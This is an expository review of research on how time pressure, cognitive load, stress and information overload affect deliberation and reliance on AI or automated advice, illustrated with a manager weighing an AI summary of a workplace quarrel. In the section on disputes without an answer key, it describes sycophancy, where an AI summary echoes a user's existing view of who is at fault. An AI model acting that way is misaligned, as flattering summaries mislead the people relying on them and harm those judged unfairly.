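# Cognitive load, stress and deliberation quality in decisions made with AI advice

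## What is meant by load, stress, deliberation and reliance, and how each is measured

People now ask AI systems for advice on many decisions that they still make themselves. A doctor may read a suggested diagnosis, or a manager a summary of a complaint, before deciding. Psychologists and computer scientists study how people use such advice, including when they are short of time, overloaded or upset. People in these conditions may deliberate less. Deliberation means searching for evidence, comparing options and checking a first answer before deciding. People who deliberate less may rely more on the AI, although experiments do not always find this.

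Suppose a manager, at the end of a ten-hour day, has to deal with a quarrel between two employees, Anna and Ben. Ben sent some figures late, and Anna complained about him in front of a client. The manager pastes forty emails into an AI system and asks for a summary. According to the summary, Ben promised the figures for Tuesday and sent them on Thursday. The summary also portrays Ben as an unreliable colleague and recommends a written warning.

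If the manager adopts the dates, which she can check against the emails, she has accepted an answer. If she adopts the rest of the summary, she has accepted a dispute framing, which is an account of a conflict that fixes which facts matter, who is at fault and which remedies she considers. A different summary with the same dates could present the affair as a public humiliation, blame Anna and propose an apology. Most experiments on AI advice measure what people do with answers, and whether their results carry over to framings is an open question. To consider it, it helps to know what the experimenters did to participants and what they counted.

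### Time pressure, load, overload and stress

Time pressure is a deadline short enough to change how a person decides. A countdown alone doesn't guarantee this, so careful experimenters first measure how long people take without a limit. De Neys and Raoelison (2025), in *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, did this for a task in which participants read a short description of a quick or a slow thinker and rated that person's reasoning. Without a limit, participants took 12.1 seconds on average. The researchers then set a deadline of 6 seconds, about the time the fastest quarter had needed, and turned the screen yellow shortly before it expired. The average response time fell to 5.2 seconds. The deadline therefore did hurry people, though response times cannot show which steps they skipped.

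Cognitive load is the demand that a task, or a second task done at the same time, places on working memory. Working memory holds only a few elements at once, and only for seconds unless the person rehearses them (IEEE, *Cognitive load*). Many psychologists think deliberation depends on working memory, and *Rethinking fast and slow* (Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues, 2016) describes it that way, so filling working memory with something else should hinder deliberation. The standard way to impose load is to make people remember something while they decide. In *Separate and unequal*, for example, participants remembered either a two-digit or an eight-digit number while they judged people in short moral vignettes, a task fairly close to the manager's.

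Correct recall is evidence that participants did the second task, but not that the task added to their mental load. In *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, participants under high load recalled their dot patterns slightly better (91 per cent) than participants under low load (88 per cent). *Consumer Preference for Food Bundles under Cognitive Load* has a more convincing check: participants who held seven digits in mind solved arithmetic problems about 9 per cent less accurately. Some experiments have no such check. In *Visual attention predicts risky supplement decisions in recreational fitness*, half the participants did a demanding colour-naming task for thirty seconds and then chose a supplement. The researchers deliberately did not test whether the task imposed load, and because it ended before the choice began, it is doubtful how much load remained.

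Researchers also ask people how hard they had to work. The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, which has ratings for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Its total score is convenient, but a deadline and a memory task can both raise it, so researchers need the separate ratings to distinguish time pressure from load.

Making these manipulations stronger can mean discarding more participants, which leaves only those who coped. De Neys and Raoelison ran one study with a 6-second deadline and a simple pattern to remember, and discarded 5 of 240 participants for missing deadlines or failing the memory task. With a 5.5-second deadline and a harder pattern, they discarded 43.

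Information overload is more relevant material than a person can process in the time available. Forty emails are too many for ten minutes but manageable in an afternoon. Experimenters produce overload by giving participants more documents, options or attributes, and check it by asking them whether they felt overwhelmed. *Dealing with information overload* (Arnold, Goldschmitt and Rigotti, 2023) found no single accepted definition across disciplines. The definitions share an inverted U, in which more information at first improves decisions and past some point makes them worse. *The role of supplier-induced demand on the occurrence of information overload* (Rötzel, 2024) places the start of overload at the top of that curve, which makes "overload harms decisions" true by definition. An experiment avoids this circularity only if the researchers fix the amount of material in advance and then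 measure decision quality separately.

An AI summary can sometimes reduce a manager's overload by leaving less to read. But fluent text can contain unsupported claims, and *GenAI literacy and perceived decision quality in e-commerce* notes that checking it adds to the work of comparing alternatives.

Acute stress is a short-lived bodily and emotional response to a threat or demand, and is distinct from time pressure alone. Researchers usually induce it in the laboratory with the Trier Social Stress Test, a mock job interview that Frisch, Häusser and Mojzisch (2015) describe in detail in *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm*. Participants get three minutes to prepare and five minutes to argue that they are the best candidate. They then spend five minutes counting down in fixed steps, for example from 2023 in steps of 17. A committee in white lab coats watches without smiling or nodding,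 and a camera records everything. In about 70 to 80 per cent of participants, cortisol, a stress hormone measured in saliva, rises to two or three times the level in a control group. The other 20 to 30 per cent are counted in the stress group even though they don't show this hormonal response.

Counting backwards before a committee is also mentally demanding, so comparing people who do it with people who rest would mix stress with load. The best control condition keeps the talking, the standing and some arithmetic but removes the committee and the camera, and almost nobody in it shows a stress response. *The effects of psychosocial stress on intergroup resource allocation* takes this approach, comparing groups that have the same cognitive load and speaking time but differ in social evaluation. Without such a control, a study cannot show that stress, rather than a tiring 15-minute task, changed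 people's decisions.

Bodily measures of stress have their own problems. Heart rate responds within seconds, but it also rises when people stand up and talk. Cortisol responds more slowly and follows a daily rhythm, so *Acute stress affects risk taking but not ambiguity aversion* started every session at half past two and took seven saliva samples. Bodily measures and questionnaires may also give different results. Frisch and colleagues describe an experiment in which encouragement from a partner lowered men's cortisol response, but participants in every condition reported moderate stress. Two studies can therefore both use "stressed" correctly and mean different things by it.

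### What counts as evidence of deliberation

Nobody can observe deliberation directly, and the easiest substitute is response time, with quick answers treated as unreflective. But people also choose quickly when they clearly prefer one option. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which 25 people chose repeatedly between two ways of splitting money with someone else. Selfish choices took about 2.8 seconds and generous ones about 3.1, but this doesn't show that selfishness is intuitive. Participants chose the selfish option 64 per cent of the time, and the difference in speed disappeared once the researchers allowed for the strength of each preference. In a further experiment, they made the link between speed and selfishness appear, vanish or reverse by varying the price of generosity.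 A manager who signs the warning within twenty seconds may therefore have skipped the thinking or had an easy case.

A long response time is not reliable evidence of deliberation either. De Neys and Raoelison made some participants wait at least 20 seconds before answering, and they note that enforced waiting need not increase deliberation. Even an instruction to deliberate does not reliably slow people down. In one study in *Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses*, participants who planned to deliberate took 9.5 seconds, compared with 5.6 seconds for those who planned to be spontaneous. In another, they took exactly as long as a control group that had no such plan. People also need time to read AI advice, so a longer response time may reflect more reading and no additional thought.

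A second method is to record what people look up. Researchers put the facts of a case behind headings on a screen and log which ones a participant opens, in what order and for how long. This measures the search for evidence, which is only part of deliberation. The manager could open all forty emails and look only for further proof against Ben, while a more experienced colleague could judge well after opening three.

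Deliberation is also measured with problems that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but a quick check shows that it costs five. An error on such a problem suggests that the person accepted the first answer that came to mind, although weak arithmetic also causes errors. A correct answer doesn't show that the person deliberated, because the most accurate reasoners often reach sound answers intuitively, as De Neys and Raoelison point out. A person under load may therefore keep answering correctly while deliberating very little.

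These measures have different flaws, so they give stronger evidence when used together. If a deadline halves response time and participants also open fewer documents, reduced deliberation is a much better explanation than if only one of these changes had occurred.

### Following advice, rightly and wrongly

Automation bias means using an automated system's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, includes Mosier and colleagues' definition of it as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to commission errors and omission errors. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a doctor obeys a false alert. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, for example, participants overlooked prescribing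 errors when no alert appeared. Similarly, if the summary of the quarrel leaves out an email in which Anna moved the deadline to Thursday, and the manager never looks for one, the manager commits an omission error. Experiments in which the AI system answers every question are poor at detecting omission errors.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, report from earlier reviews that automation bias is more closely related to cognitive load than to multitasking itself, and that it grows as the output becomes harder to verify. This gives some reason to expect automation bias with summaries of long correspondence, because verifying them means reading the correspondence.

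Overreliance is following AI advice when it is wrong. Underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. The table sets out the possibilities.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct decision | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Chance of a correct decision |

Following advice more often moves people leftwards in both rows, and whether that is bad depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose an AI system answers 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. People who follow it 60 per cent of the time, without being able to tell good advice from bad, get 56 right (48 by following good advice and 8 by rejecting bad). If a deadline pushes them to follow it 90 per cent of the time, they accept 18 wrong answers instead of 12, but they get 74 questions right. With a system that answers only 30 questions correctly,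 the same change in behaviour reduces their right answers from 46 to 34.

Distrusting all advice has a similar defect. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, found in data on art judgements that participants who better resisted misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct. The goal is for people to tell good advice from bad, and an agreement rate alone cannot measure that.

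A person who gives the same wrong answer as the AI system might have made that mistake alone. A stricter measure is therefore negative consultation, in which wrong advice turns a correct first judgement into an incorrect one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure in an experiment with pathologists estimating tumour cells. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and finds that one common scheme records overreliance whenever the advice and the final decision are both wrong, while another leaves out cases in which the person was wrong from the start. Overreliance rates from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

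For numerical judgements the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the manager thinks a project needs 10 more days, the AI system forecasts 20, and she settles on 14, the weight is (14 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 0.4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the forecast, and 1 means she adopted it. The first estimate is needed because, as *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains, a final estimate close to the advice may come from someone who moved a long way toward it or from someone who started there.

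For comparison, Rosbach and colleagues cite an average weight of about 0.3 in research on advice generally and 0.54 among general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with AI. They give 0.5 as a sensible weight for well-meant, independent advice. The weight should be higher than that when the adviser knows far more than the person deciding.

The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when the two are close. Someone who starts at 19 days, hears 20 and ends at 22 gets a weight of 3, and someone who moves away from the advice gets a negative weight. Many researchers limit such values to the range from 0 to 1, which keeps the statistics manageable but hides unusual reactions.

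Measuring a change of mind requires a first answer, and asking for one is itself a well-known form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes a person think before seeing or accepting AI advice. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants decided, saw the advice and decided again. The tired manager read the summary first, so experiments of this design may well understate how much people in her position rely on what they read.

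### When there is no answer key

Almost everything in the previous paragraphs assumes that somebody knows the right answer. Some questions in a quarrel do have a known answer, such as when Ben sent the figures, which is recorded in the emails. But no record settles whether the quarrel is mainly about lateness or humiliation, so researchers cannot place the manager's acceptance of the framing in the two-by-two table. They can still measure whether a framing changed her judgement by looking at how she divides blame, how certain she is, and what she intends to do.

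A workable experiment gives everyone the same emails and randomly assigns each person one of two summaries. Both summaries get the dates right, but one faults Ben and the other faults Anna. Participants then divide 100 points of blame between Ben and Anna. If readers of the first summary give Ben 70 points on average and readers of the second give him 45, the difference in framing shifted the blame by 25 points. Giving half of each group a deadline would test whether time pressure makes this shift larger. The size of the shift would not measure which group judged better.

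Certainty needs its own question because of sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with or approve of the user more than the facts support. If the manager was already annoyed with Ben and her request showed it, a sycophantic summary would repeat her own view. Her division of blame would hardly change, and a measure like the weight of advice would show no effect, yet she may go from fairly sure to completely sure and see no point in hearing Ben's side. Asking whether she would issue the warning, talk to both employees first or ask for the missing emails captures some of this change. Researchers have asked people who discussed their own conflicts with a chatbot similar questions about what they intended to do, though people may not act as they intend.

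## Experiments on threatened, hurried and distracted decision-makers without AI

Decades of psychology experiments from before chatbots show which parts of deliberation people drop first under pressure, and so where AI advice might replace a person's own thinking. The parts they drop depend on the kind of pressure. Threatened people tend to stop searching too early, while people with a deadline read faster and also read less. Distracted people may read everything and still fail to discount what they know to be false, although later experimenters have had trouble reproducing that finding.

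### Choosing under threat of an electric shock

An experiment published in 1987 tested whether people under stress fail to look at all the options before choosing one. On a computer, 101 undergraduates aged 20 to 40 solved decision problems with no time limit. One group faced the threat of electric shocks that they could control, another faced the threat of shocks that they could not control, and the rest faced no threat.

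The threatened students more often answered before they had considered all the alternatives, and they considered them in a less orderly way. Having control over the shocks made no difference. Students' search patterns also correlated with how often they found the correct solution, so incomplete search probably caused some of their errors. The correlation doesn't prove this, because weaker problem-solvers may search badly even when they are calm.

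There was no deadline, so a lack of time cannot explain the result. But this doesn't show that the threat reduced anyone's mental capacity. People waiting for a shock may answer early because they want to get the task over with.

Separate evidence that stress reduces mental capacity comes from tests of executive functions, the mental abilities with which people control their attention and actions. In 2016 Shields and colleagues statistically combined many experiments on these abilities in a meta-analysis. According to Dang (2017), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, they found that acute stress impaired working memory and cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between tasks or ways of thinking. Stress also made people worse at ignoring irrelevant information, but better at holding back a habitual response. Anyone comparing six options has to remember the ones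 already seen, so a weaker working memory would make a complete comparison harder. The improvement in holding back responses does not fit easily with the popular idea that stressed people just act on impulse.

Dang doubts the results on ignoring information and holding back responses, and argues that the meta-analysis put several tests in the wrong category. For example, Dang would count the forward span test, in which people repeat a list in the order they received it, as a test of working memory. Shields (2017), in *Response*, replies that the categories followed earlier research and that there is little support in the literature for Dang's alternative. Moving a test into the working-memory category would also change the average for working memory.

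Individual experiments don't always show the impairment. In *Physical Activity versus Psychological Stress*, 15 minutes of stress raised cortisol about as much as vigorous exercise did, but neither changed performance on a working-memory test, either immediately afterwards or 35 minutes later.

According to *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States*, another meta-analysis, on decisions under uncertainty, found that stress had a significant effect only when seeking rewards and taking risks was a disadvantage. Stress may draw people towards large, immediate rewards. It may also make them decide unsystematically, without considering every option, as the students threatened with shocks did. This evidence suggests that studies may find no harm from stress if they use a task in which risk-taking is an advantage.

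### Fifteen seconds to choose a gamble

A deadline limits a person's time but may not impair their abilities. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, studied how people use the time they have left. They gave 16 Duke University students 40 choices, each between four gambles with four possible outcomes. Payoffs ranged from one cent to $9.99. Afterwards, the researchers picked one choice at random, played the gamble the student had chosen, and paid the winnings.

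The computer hid the probabilities and payoffs behind boxes, which opened only while the mouse was on them, and logged each student's search. Students had no time limit on half the choices. On the other half, a clock on the screen disappeared over 15 seconds, then a beep sounded and no more boxes would open. Students in pilot tests had taken about 50 seconds without a limit, so 15 seconds was a severe limit. In a follow-up study, 10 other students had 25 seconds.

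| | No limit | 15 seconds | No limit (follow-up) | 25 seconds (follow-up) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened | 35.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 23.2 |
| Seconds per box | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Share of looking time on the most likely outcome | 37% | 40% | 31% | 33% |

Under both time limits, students spent less time on each box and opened far fewer boxes. With 15 seconds, they also concentrated more on the most likely outcome. With 25 seconds, they shifted in a similar way, but the change was not statistically significant.

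The students appeared to change strategy under the 15-second limit but not under the 25-second one. With 15 seconds, they moved somewhat away from reading everything about one gamble before going on to the next, and towards comparing what all four gambles would pay for a single outcome, such as the most likely one.

Payne and colleagues suggest that people respond to a deadline in a fixed order. They first speed up, then concentrate on the most important information, and change their strategy only when those adjustments are not enough. This is a reasonable reading of the results, but the evidence for the order is thin. The study compared two small groups of different people and did not follow the same person as the deadline tightened. The change in search order under the 15-second limit was also borderline (p = 0.059).

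People have good reason to change strategy when time is very short. Payne and colleagues showed this in a computer simulation that applied ten decision rules to thousands of random problems. The most thorough rule multiplies every payoff by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. Another rule, elimination by aspects, starts with the most important attribute, discards every option that falls below a cutoff on it, and repeats this with the next attribute until one option is left. The researchers scored each rule on a scale from 0, no better than picking at random, to 1, as good as the thorough rule with unlimited time. When they allowed each rule only 50 elementary steps, such as reading or adding a number, the thorough rule scored between 0.12 and 0.28, depending on the type of problem, while elimination by aspects scored between 0.48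 and 0.65. The thorough rule did badly because it ran out of time after fully evaluating some options and before reaching the others.

One of the students' problems shows how little a shortcut can cost. Its most likely outcome had a probability of 69 per cent, and a student who looked only at that outcome, ignoring three-quarters of the payoffs, would have chosen the gamble that paid $8.47 if it occurred. That gamble is worth $6.12 on average, which is 30 cents less than the best of the four, at $6.42, and well above the $4.47 average for a random pick.

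The students did not make good use of such shortcuts at first. On the same 0-to-1 scale, their accuracy in the first half of the session was 0.63 without a time limit and 0.33 with a 15-second limit. In the second half it was 0.61 without the limit and 0.63 with it. After 20 practice problems, time pressure no longer lowered accuracy, even though the students had not yet seen any gamble played out. A manager who settles two or three quarrels a year gets much less practice, and quarrels vary more than these gambles did.

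*When time is money* reports experiments on opportunity-cost time pressure, in which there is no fixed deadline but waiting reduces what a person stands to gain. Participants generally adapted well, but under this kind of pressure, those told to put accuracy first earned a lower expected payoff than those told to save effort.

### Crime reports with false statements in red

Distraction creates a different problem, since a distracted person may have read everything. In the best-known experiment on this, reported in *You can't not believe everything you read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) asked people to act as trial judges and propose prison terms. Participants read two crime reports (about robberies, according to Marsh and Yang, 2017) as the text moved across a screen. They knew that true statements appeared in black and false ones in red. The false statements made the crime look worse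 in one report and less serious in the other.

Digits moved across the screen below the text while the false statements were showing. Half the participants had to press a button whenever they saw a 5, and the others could ignore the digits. If people can set aside what they know to be false, the false statements should not have affected the prison terms that either group recommended. *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, an essay that recounts the experiment, reports the average terms.

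| | Red statements made the crime look worse | Red statements excused the crime |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for the digit 5 | about 11 years | 5.83 years |
| Reading only | 7.03 years | 6.03 years |

The false statements shifted the sentence by one year among participants who only read, but nearly doubled it among those who also watched for digits. Distracted participants also remembered more of the false statements as true, though their memory for the true statements was no worse. In a third experiment, participants rated the likeability of a college student instead of sentencing criminals, and time pressure replaced the digit task. Those under pressure were also more likely to believe false information.

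The explanation comes from an earlier paper, *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990). On this account, which the researchers trace to Spinoza, people accept a statement in the act of understanding it. Rejecting it is a separate, later step that takes effort. Load or haste can interrupt that step, leaving the person believing the statement. The researchers attribute the opposite view to Descartes, that people can understand a statement before deciding whether to believe it.

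In one of the earlier experiments, participants learned supposed translations of Hopi words, for example that a "tica" is a fox. Each statement appeared on the screen for eight seconds, followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials a tone interrupted participants, and they had to respond to it as fast as they could. They later recalled 55 per cent of the false statements correctly when there had been no interruption and 35 per cent when there had been one. For true statements, the figures were 55 per cent without an interruption and 58 per cent with one.

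Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, objected that these results depend on an unusual kind of falsehood. Someone who learns that a tica is not a fox still doesn't know what a tica is, so they can remember the correction only by storing the original claim with a mental label of "false". Many corrections are more informative. Someone who learns that the claim "this man owns a television" is false has learned something distinctive about him and can remember that instead.

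To test the objection, Hasson and colleagues showed 20 Princeton undergraduates faces with statements about the people pictured, and sometimes interrupted them with a tone. The interruption again made people misremember false statements as true when the statements told them little if false, such as "this person drinks tea for breakfast". It had no such effect on statements that were informative when false. The objection applies to the crime reports because the researchers who wrote them deliberately chose false statements that readers could not turn into true ones by negating them.

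In another experiment Hasson and colleagues tested whether people treat a statement as true when they do not know whether it is. Participants read a statement about a person, then quickly decided whether a string of letters was a word. They recognised words that the statement implied faster if they knew the statement was true than if they did not yet know. One such word was "optimist", after a description of someone who expects the best. The experiment had only 16 participants, all undergraduates, but it suggests that people can suspend belief, which counts against the claim that understanding always includes believing.

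The crime-report experiment has not replicated cleanly. *The Power of the Truth Bias* (Pantazi, Kissine and Klein, 2018) describes an experiment in which students in Brussels listened to French versions of the reports, with one speaker reading the true statements and another the false ones. The researchers distracted half of the students by asking them to count forms of the verb *avoir*. The false statements influenced the judgements of all 74 participants whose data the researchers analysed, but did not influence the distracted group more. Judgements of the two criminals differed by 0.48 standard deviations in the distracted group and 0.57 in the other group.

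Pantazi and colleagues then ran a version much closer to the original, with moving text, coloured statements and digits to watch for. The false statements again shifted people's judgements, by 1.35 standard deviations with load and 1.00 without it, and the difference was again not reliable. It was in the same direction as in the 1993 experiment, however, and a study with 43 participants could easily have missed a moderate effect. Participants also responded correctly on only 18 per cent of the digit trials, so it is unclear how much the digits distracted them from reading. They remembered the statements less accurately under load, which suggests that the task had some effect.

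The replications therefore weaken the claim that cognitive load is what makes people susceptible to statements labelled as false. Even undistracted participants were influenced by statements they knew to be false. In experiments, practising judges were similarly influenced by evidence they had themselves ruled inadmissible, such as a plaintiff's earlier criminal convictions, although they managed to ignore some other kinds of improper evidence.

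This is closer to the manager's situation than the gambles are. Suppose the AI summary includes an allegation that Ben has mocked Anna before, with a warning that nothing in the emails supports it. The manager may understand the warning and still judge Ben more harshly. If the Brussels results are right, a quiet office would not prevent this, and it would be better to leave the allegation out.

### Too much information

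Shopping experiments by Jacoby, Speller and Kohn (1974) provided some of the most influential early evidence for the inverted U, in which more information helps only up to a point. They varied the number of brands that people chose between and the number of facts about each brand, and counted a choice as correct if it matched the person's own stated preferences. They concluded that a large total amount of information led to worse choices, even though shoppers felt more satisfied with them.

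Critics soon objected to the way they had counted correct choices. A shopper who picks at random finds the best brand 25 per cent of the time among four brands, but only about 6 per cent of the time among 16. The number of correct choices will therefore tend to fall as brands are added, even if nobody feels overloaded. Russo (1974), in *More Information Is Better*, reanalysed the data and argued that additional facts about each brand had helped. "More information" can mean more options, which make the problem harder, or more facts about the same options, which can make it easier, at least until there are too many to read.

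The simulation by Payne and colleagues shows why a peak might exist and why its position could vary. The thorough rule takes 28 elementary steps with two options and two attributes, and 400 with eight of each. A rule that picks the option with the best score on the most important attribute takes about 21 steps in the small problem and 173 in the large one. Someone who weighs everything will run out of time well before someone who takes shortcuts, so the same file can overload one reader and not another. This also means the curve need not turn down for someone who changes strategy in time. There is probably no fixed number of emails after which managers' judgment starts to get worse.

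In their conflict model of decision making, Janis and Mann proposed a similar curve for stress, with people searching most carefully when stress is moderate because too little leaves them indifferent and too much makes them panic. Tait (1986), in *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress*, tested this with questionnaires from executives at 263 medium-size manufacturing companies that had recently opened or expanded plants, or were planning to. Of four measures of careful search, only the number of alternatives considered showed the predicted curve, and only weakly. Questionnaires are a poor way to test this, since executives may misremember how stressed they were or how many options they looked at. Even so, the result gives little reason to believe that moderate stress improves decisions.

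### Framing under a deadline and under load

None of these experiments changed only the description of a choice. Research on framing effects does this, usually with choices about money. Suppose someone starts with $100 and must choose between a gamble and a certain result. The experimenter can describe the certain result as keeping $40 or as losing $60. People choose the gamble more often when they read about the loss.

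In *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision Making*, Guo, Trueblood and Diederich (2017) had participants make such choices with and without time pressure. The framing effect was larger under time pressure, both when the money was hypothetical and when participants could really win it. This would be expected if the frame works through a quick emotional reaction to the word "lose", since a deadline leaves people less time to correct that reaction. Another plausible account, in which the frame shapes how people weigh the options while they think, predicts that its influence builds up over time and that a deadline makes the effect smaller.

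Cognitive load did not clearly strengthen the framing effect in *Framing Effects Under Cognitive Load* (Whitney, Rinehart and Hinson, 2008). Participants faced a similar choice and were asked to remember random letters on half the trials. The usual framing effect appeared with and without the letters. Load made people choose the gamble less often under both descriptions.

Framing effects do not seem to grow whenever people deliberate less, since the two pressures did not both strengthen them. One possible explanation is that a deadline can stop people from reading or working out the whole problem, so they take in little more than the word "keep" or "lose". People who are remembering letters can still read to the end, and may then avoid the gamble because it is more complicated to evaluate. Neither experiment establishes this explanation. A fair test would apply both pressures to the same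 people and record what they read.

These results also don't transfer directly to dispute framings. A participant who reads "lose $60" can recover the other description by subtracting 60 from 100. The manager can't do the same with a summary that attributes the quarrel to Ben's unreliability. To find another description, she would have to return to the emails and notice what the summary treats as unimportant. That takes far longer than a subtraction, so a deadline might well matter more to her than it did to the gamblers, but experiments with money cannot show that it does.

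### Where less deliberation does little harm

People can deliberate less and still decide almost as well if they consider the most important attribute first. In the simulation by Payne and colleagues, when one attribute mattered much more than the rest, choosing by that attribute alone scored 0.90 and took 60 steps on average, compared with 160 for the thorough rule.

Experts can often cope with short deadlines because they recognise what they see. Gary Klein's interviews with fireground commanders suggest that experienced commanders rarely compare several options. They identify the fire as a familiar type, think of an action that usually works, and imagine how it would go before giving the order. A short deadline does little damage to this process because it relies mostly on what commanders learned over years of earlier fires.

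Kahneman and Klein (2009) argue in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that intuitive judgements deserve trust only when the situation contains regular cues to what will happen next and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. They also warn that feeling confident is not good evidence that either condition holds. Workplace quarrels meet these conditions poorly. A manager who warns one employee seldom finds out whether the other was more to blame, and if both go quiet afterwards, she may take that as proof that she was right.

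## Automation bias under workload in flight simulators and electronic prescribing

Much of the early work on automated advice used flight simulators, because airlines were handing more of the pilot's job to computers. The aids gave simple alarms and instructions, and the researchers decided in advance when these would be wrong. This research encouraged the view that people over-rely on automation because they are too busy to check it. Later results, especially from an experiment on electronic prescribing, cast doubt on that explanation.

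### Watching the instruments while flying

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a simulated flight in four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system detected malfunctions, and they also had to look out for the ones it missed. The share of malfunctions the system caught was constant for some participants, either low or high, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

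After about 20 minutes, participants whose system had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than those whose system's reliability kept changing, which the researchers called complacency. When monitoring was the only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, and the system's reliability made no difference.

According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, the prevailing view among human-factors researchers is that automation bias occurs only when people are doing several things at once. The contrast between one task and several fits this view, but workload can't be the whole explanation. Both groups had to steer and manage fuel, and those with the changing system still caught more failures, so the others could probably have caught more too. Perhaps busy people have to leave something unwatched and choose whatever has been behaving predictably.

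To find out how many mistakes an aid causes, researchers also need people who do the same task without one. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes such an experiment, apparently the one she published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

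The eight trials, each about eight minutes long, contained 100 events in total. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the map or the gauges contradicted every one. Almost a quarter of these students followed all six.

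Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap between the two groups as a warning about modern cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and lost about 6 on the other 12. If they had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped being useful once it failed on roughly one event in five.

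On average, the students guessed that the aid's instructions were right 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent, so a belief that the aid was infallible does not explain why they followed its wrong instructions. Those who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds, which suggests that they had partly stopped treating the monitoring as their own job.

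This experiment doesn't show that workload caused the errors, because all the students had the same tasks. The aid did not seem to lighten their work. Students who had it found the session just as difficult, reported trying just as hard, and steered no better than those without it.

Skitka's next experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Working in pairs made no difference to either kind of error, perhaps partly because the researchers also gave the second crew member multiplication problems. Showing "Verify" with every instruction did not help, and neither did telling students beforehand that they must check. Students who were taught about omission and commission errors followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the usual training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

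### Prescribing with wrong alerts

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each case came with a list of medicines to prescribe, one of which was unsafe for that patient. The student was supposed to notice the unsafe medicine and leave it out.

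In simple cases, students had six pieces of information to consider, including three medicines. In complex cases they had seventeen, including eight medicines. The computer gave correct alerts in some cases and no alerts in others. In the remaining cases, it failed to flag the unsafe medicine and warned against a safe one. Students could look up any medicine in a standard drug reference, and the researchers told them to believe the reference if it disagreed with an alert.

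The table gives the percentage of students who made each error. The first two rows show omission errors and the last two commission errors.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the unsafe medicine, simple case | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% |
| Missed the unsafe medicine, complex case | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% |
| Left out a safe medicine, simple case | 3.3% | 4.2% | 69.2% |
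| Left out a safe medicine, complex case | 12.5% | 10.0% | 64.2% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the dangerous mistakes. When the support was incorrect, students performed considerably worse than they did without alerts, even though the drug reference was available throughout. Students seem to have treated the lack of an alert as a sign that a medicine was safe.

Complexity did not worsen the effect of incorrect support, which raised the share of students who missed the unsafe medicine by 33 percentage points in simple cases and 27 in complex ones, compared with no alerts. The researchers also interrupted students during some simple cases with a dose calculation that required them to remember three pieces of information. The interruptions had no reliable effect on either kind of error.

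Workload may still be harmful. Without alerts, students missed almost as many unsafe medicines in simple cases as in complex ones, so the complex cases may not have been much harder. Interrupted students could also see their half-finished orders on the screen, which made it easy to resume. A busy ward might be much more demanding than the experiment.

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera looked at cognitive load directly in a 2018 paper, apparently using data from the same experiment. Students reported higher load in the complex cases, as intended. But students who missed the unsafe medicine reported lower load than those who caught it, whether the decision support was incorrect or absent.

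If overload had caused the omissions, one would expect the students who missed errors to report higher load than the others. The researchers suggest instead that these students had not put enough mental effort into the case. That is plausible, because people rating their load may be rating how hard they tried as well as how much the task demanded.

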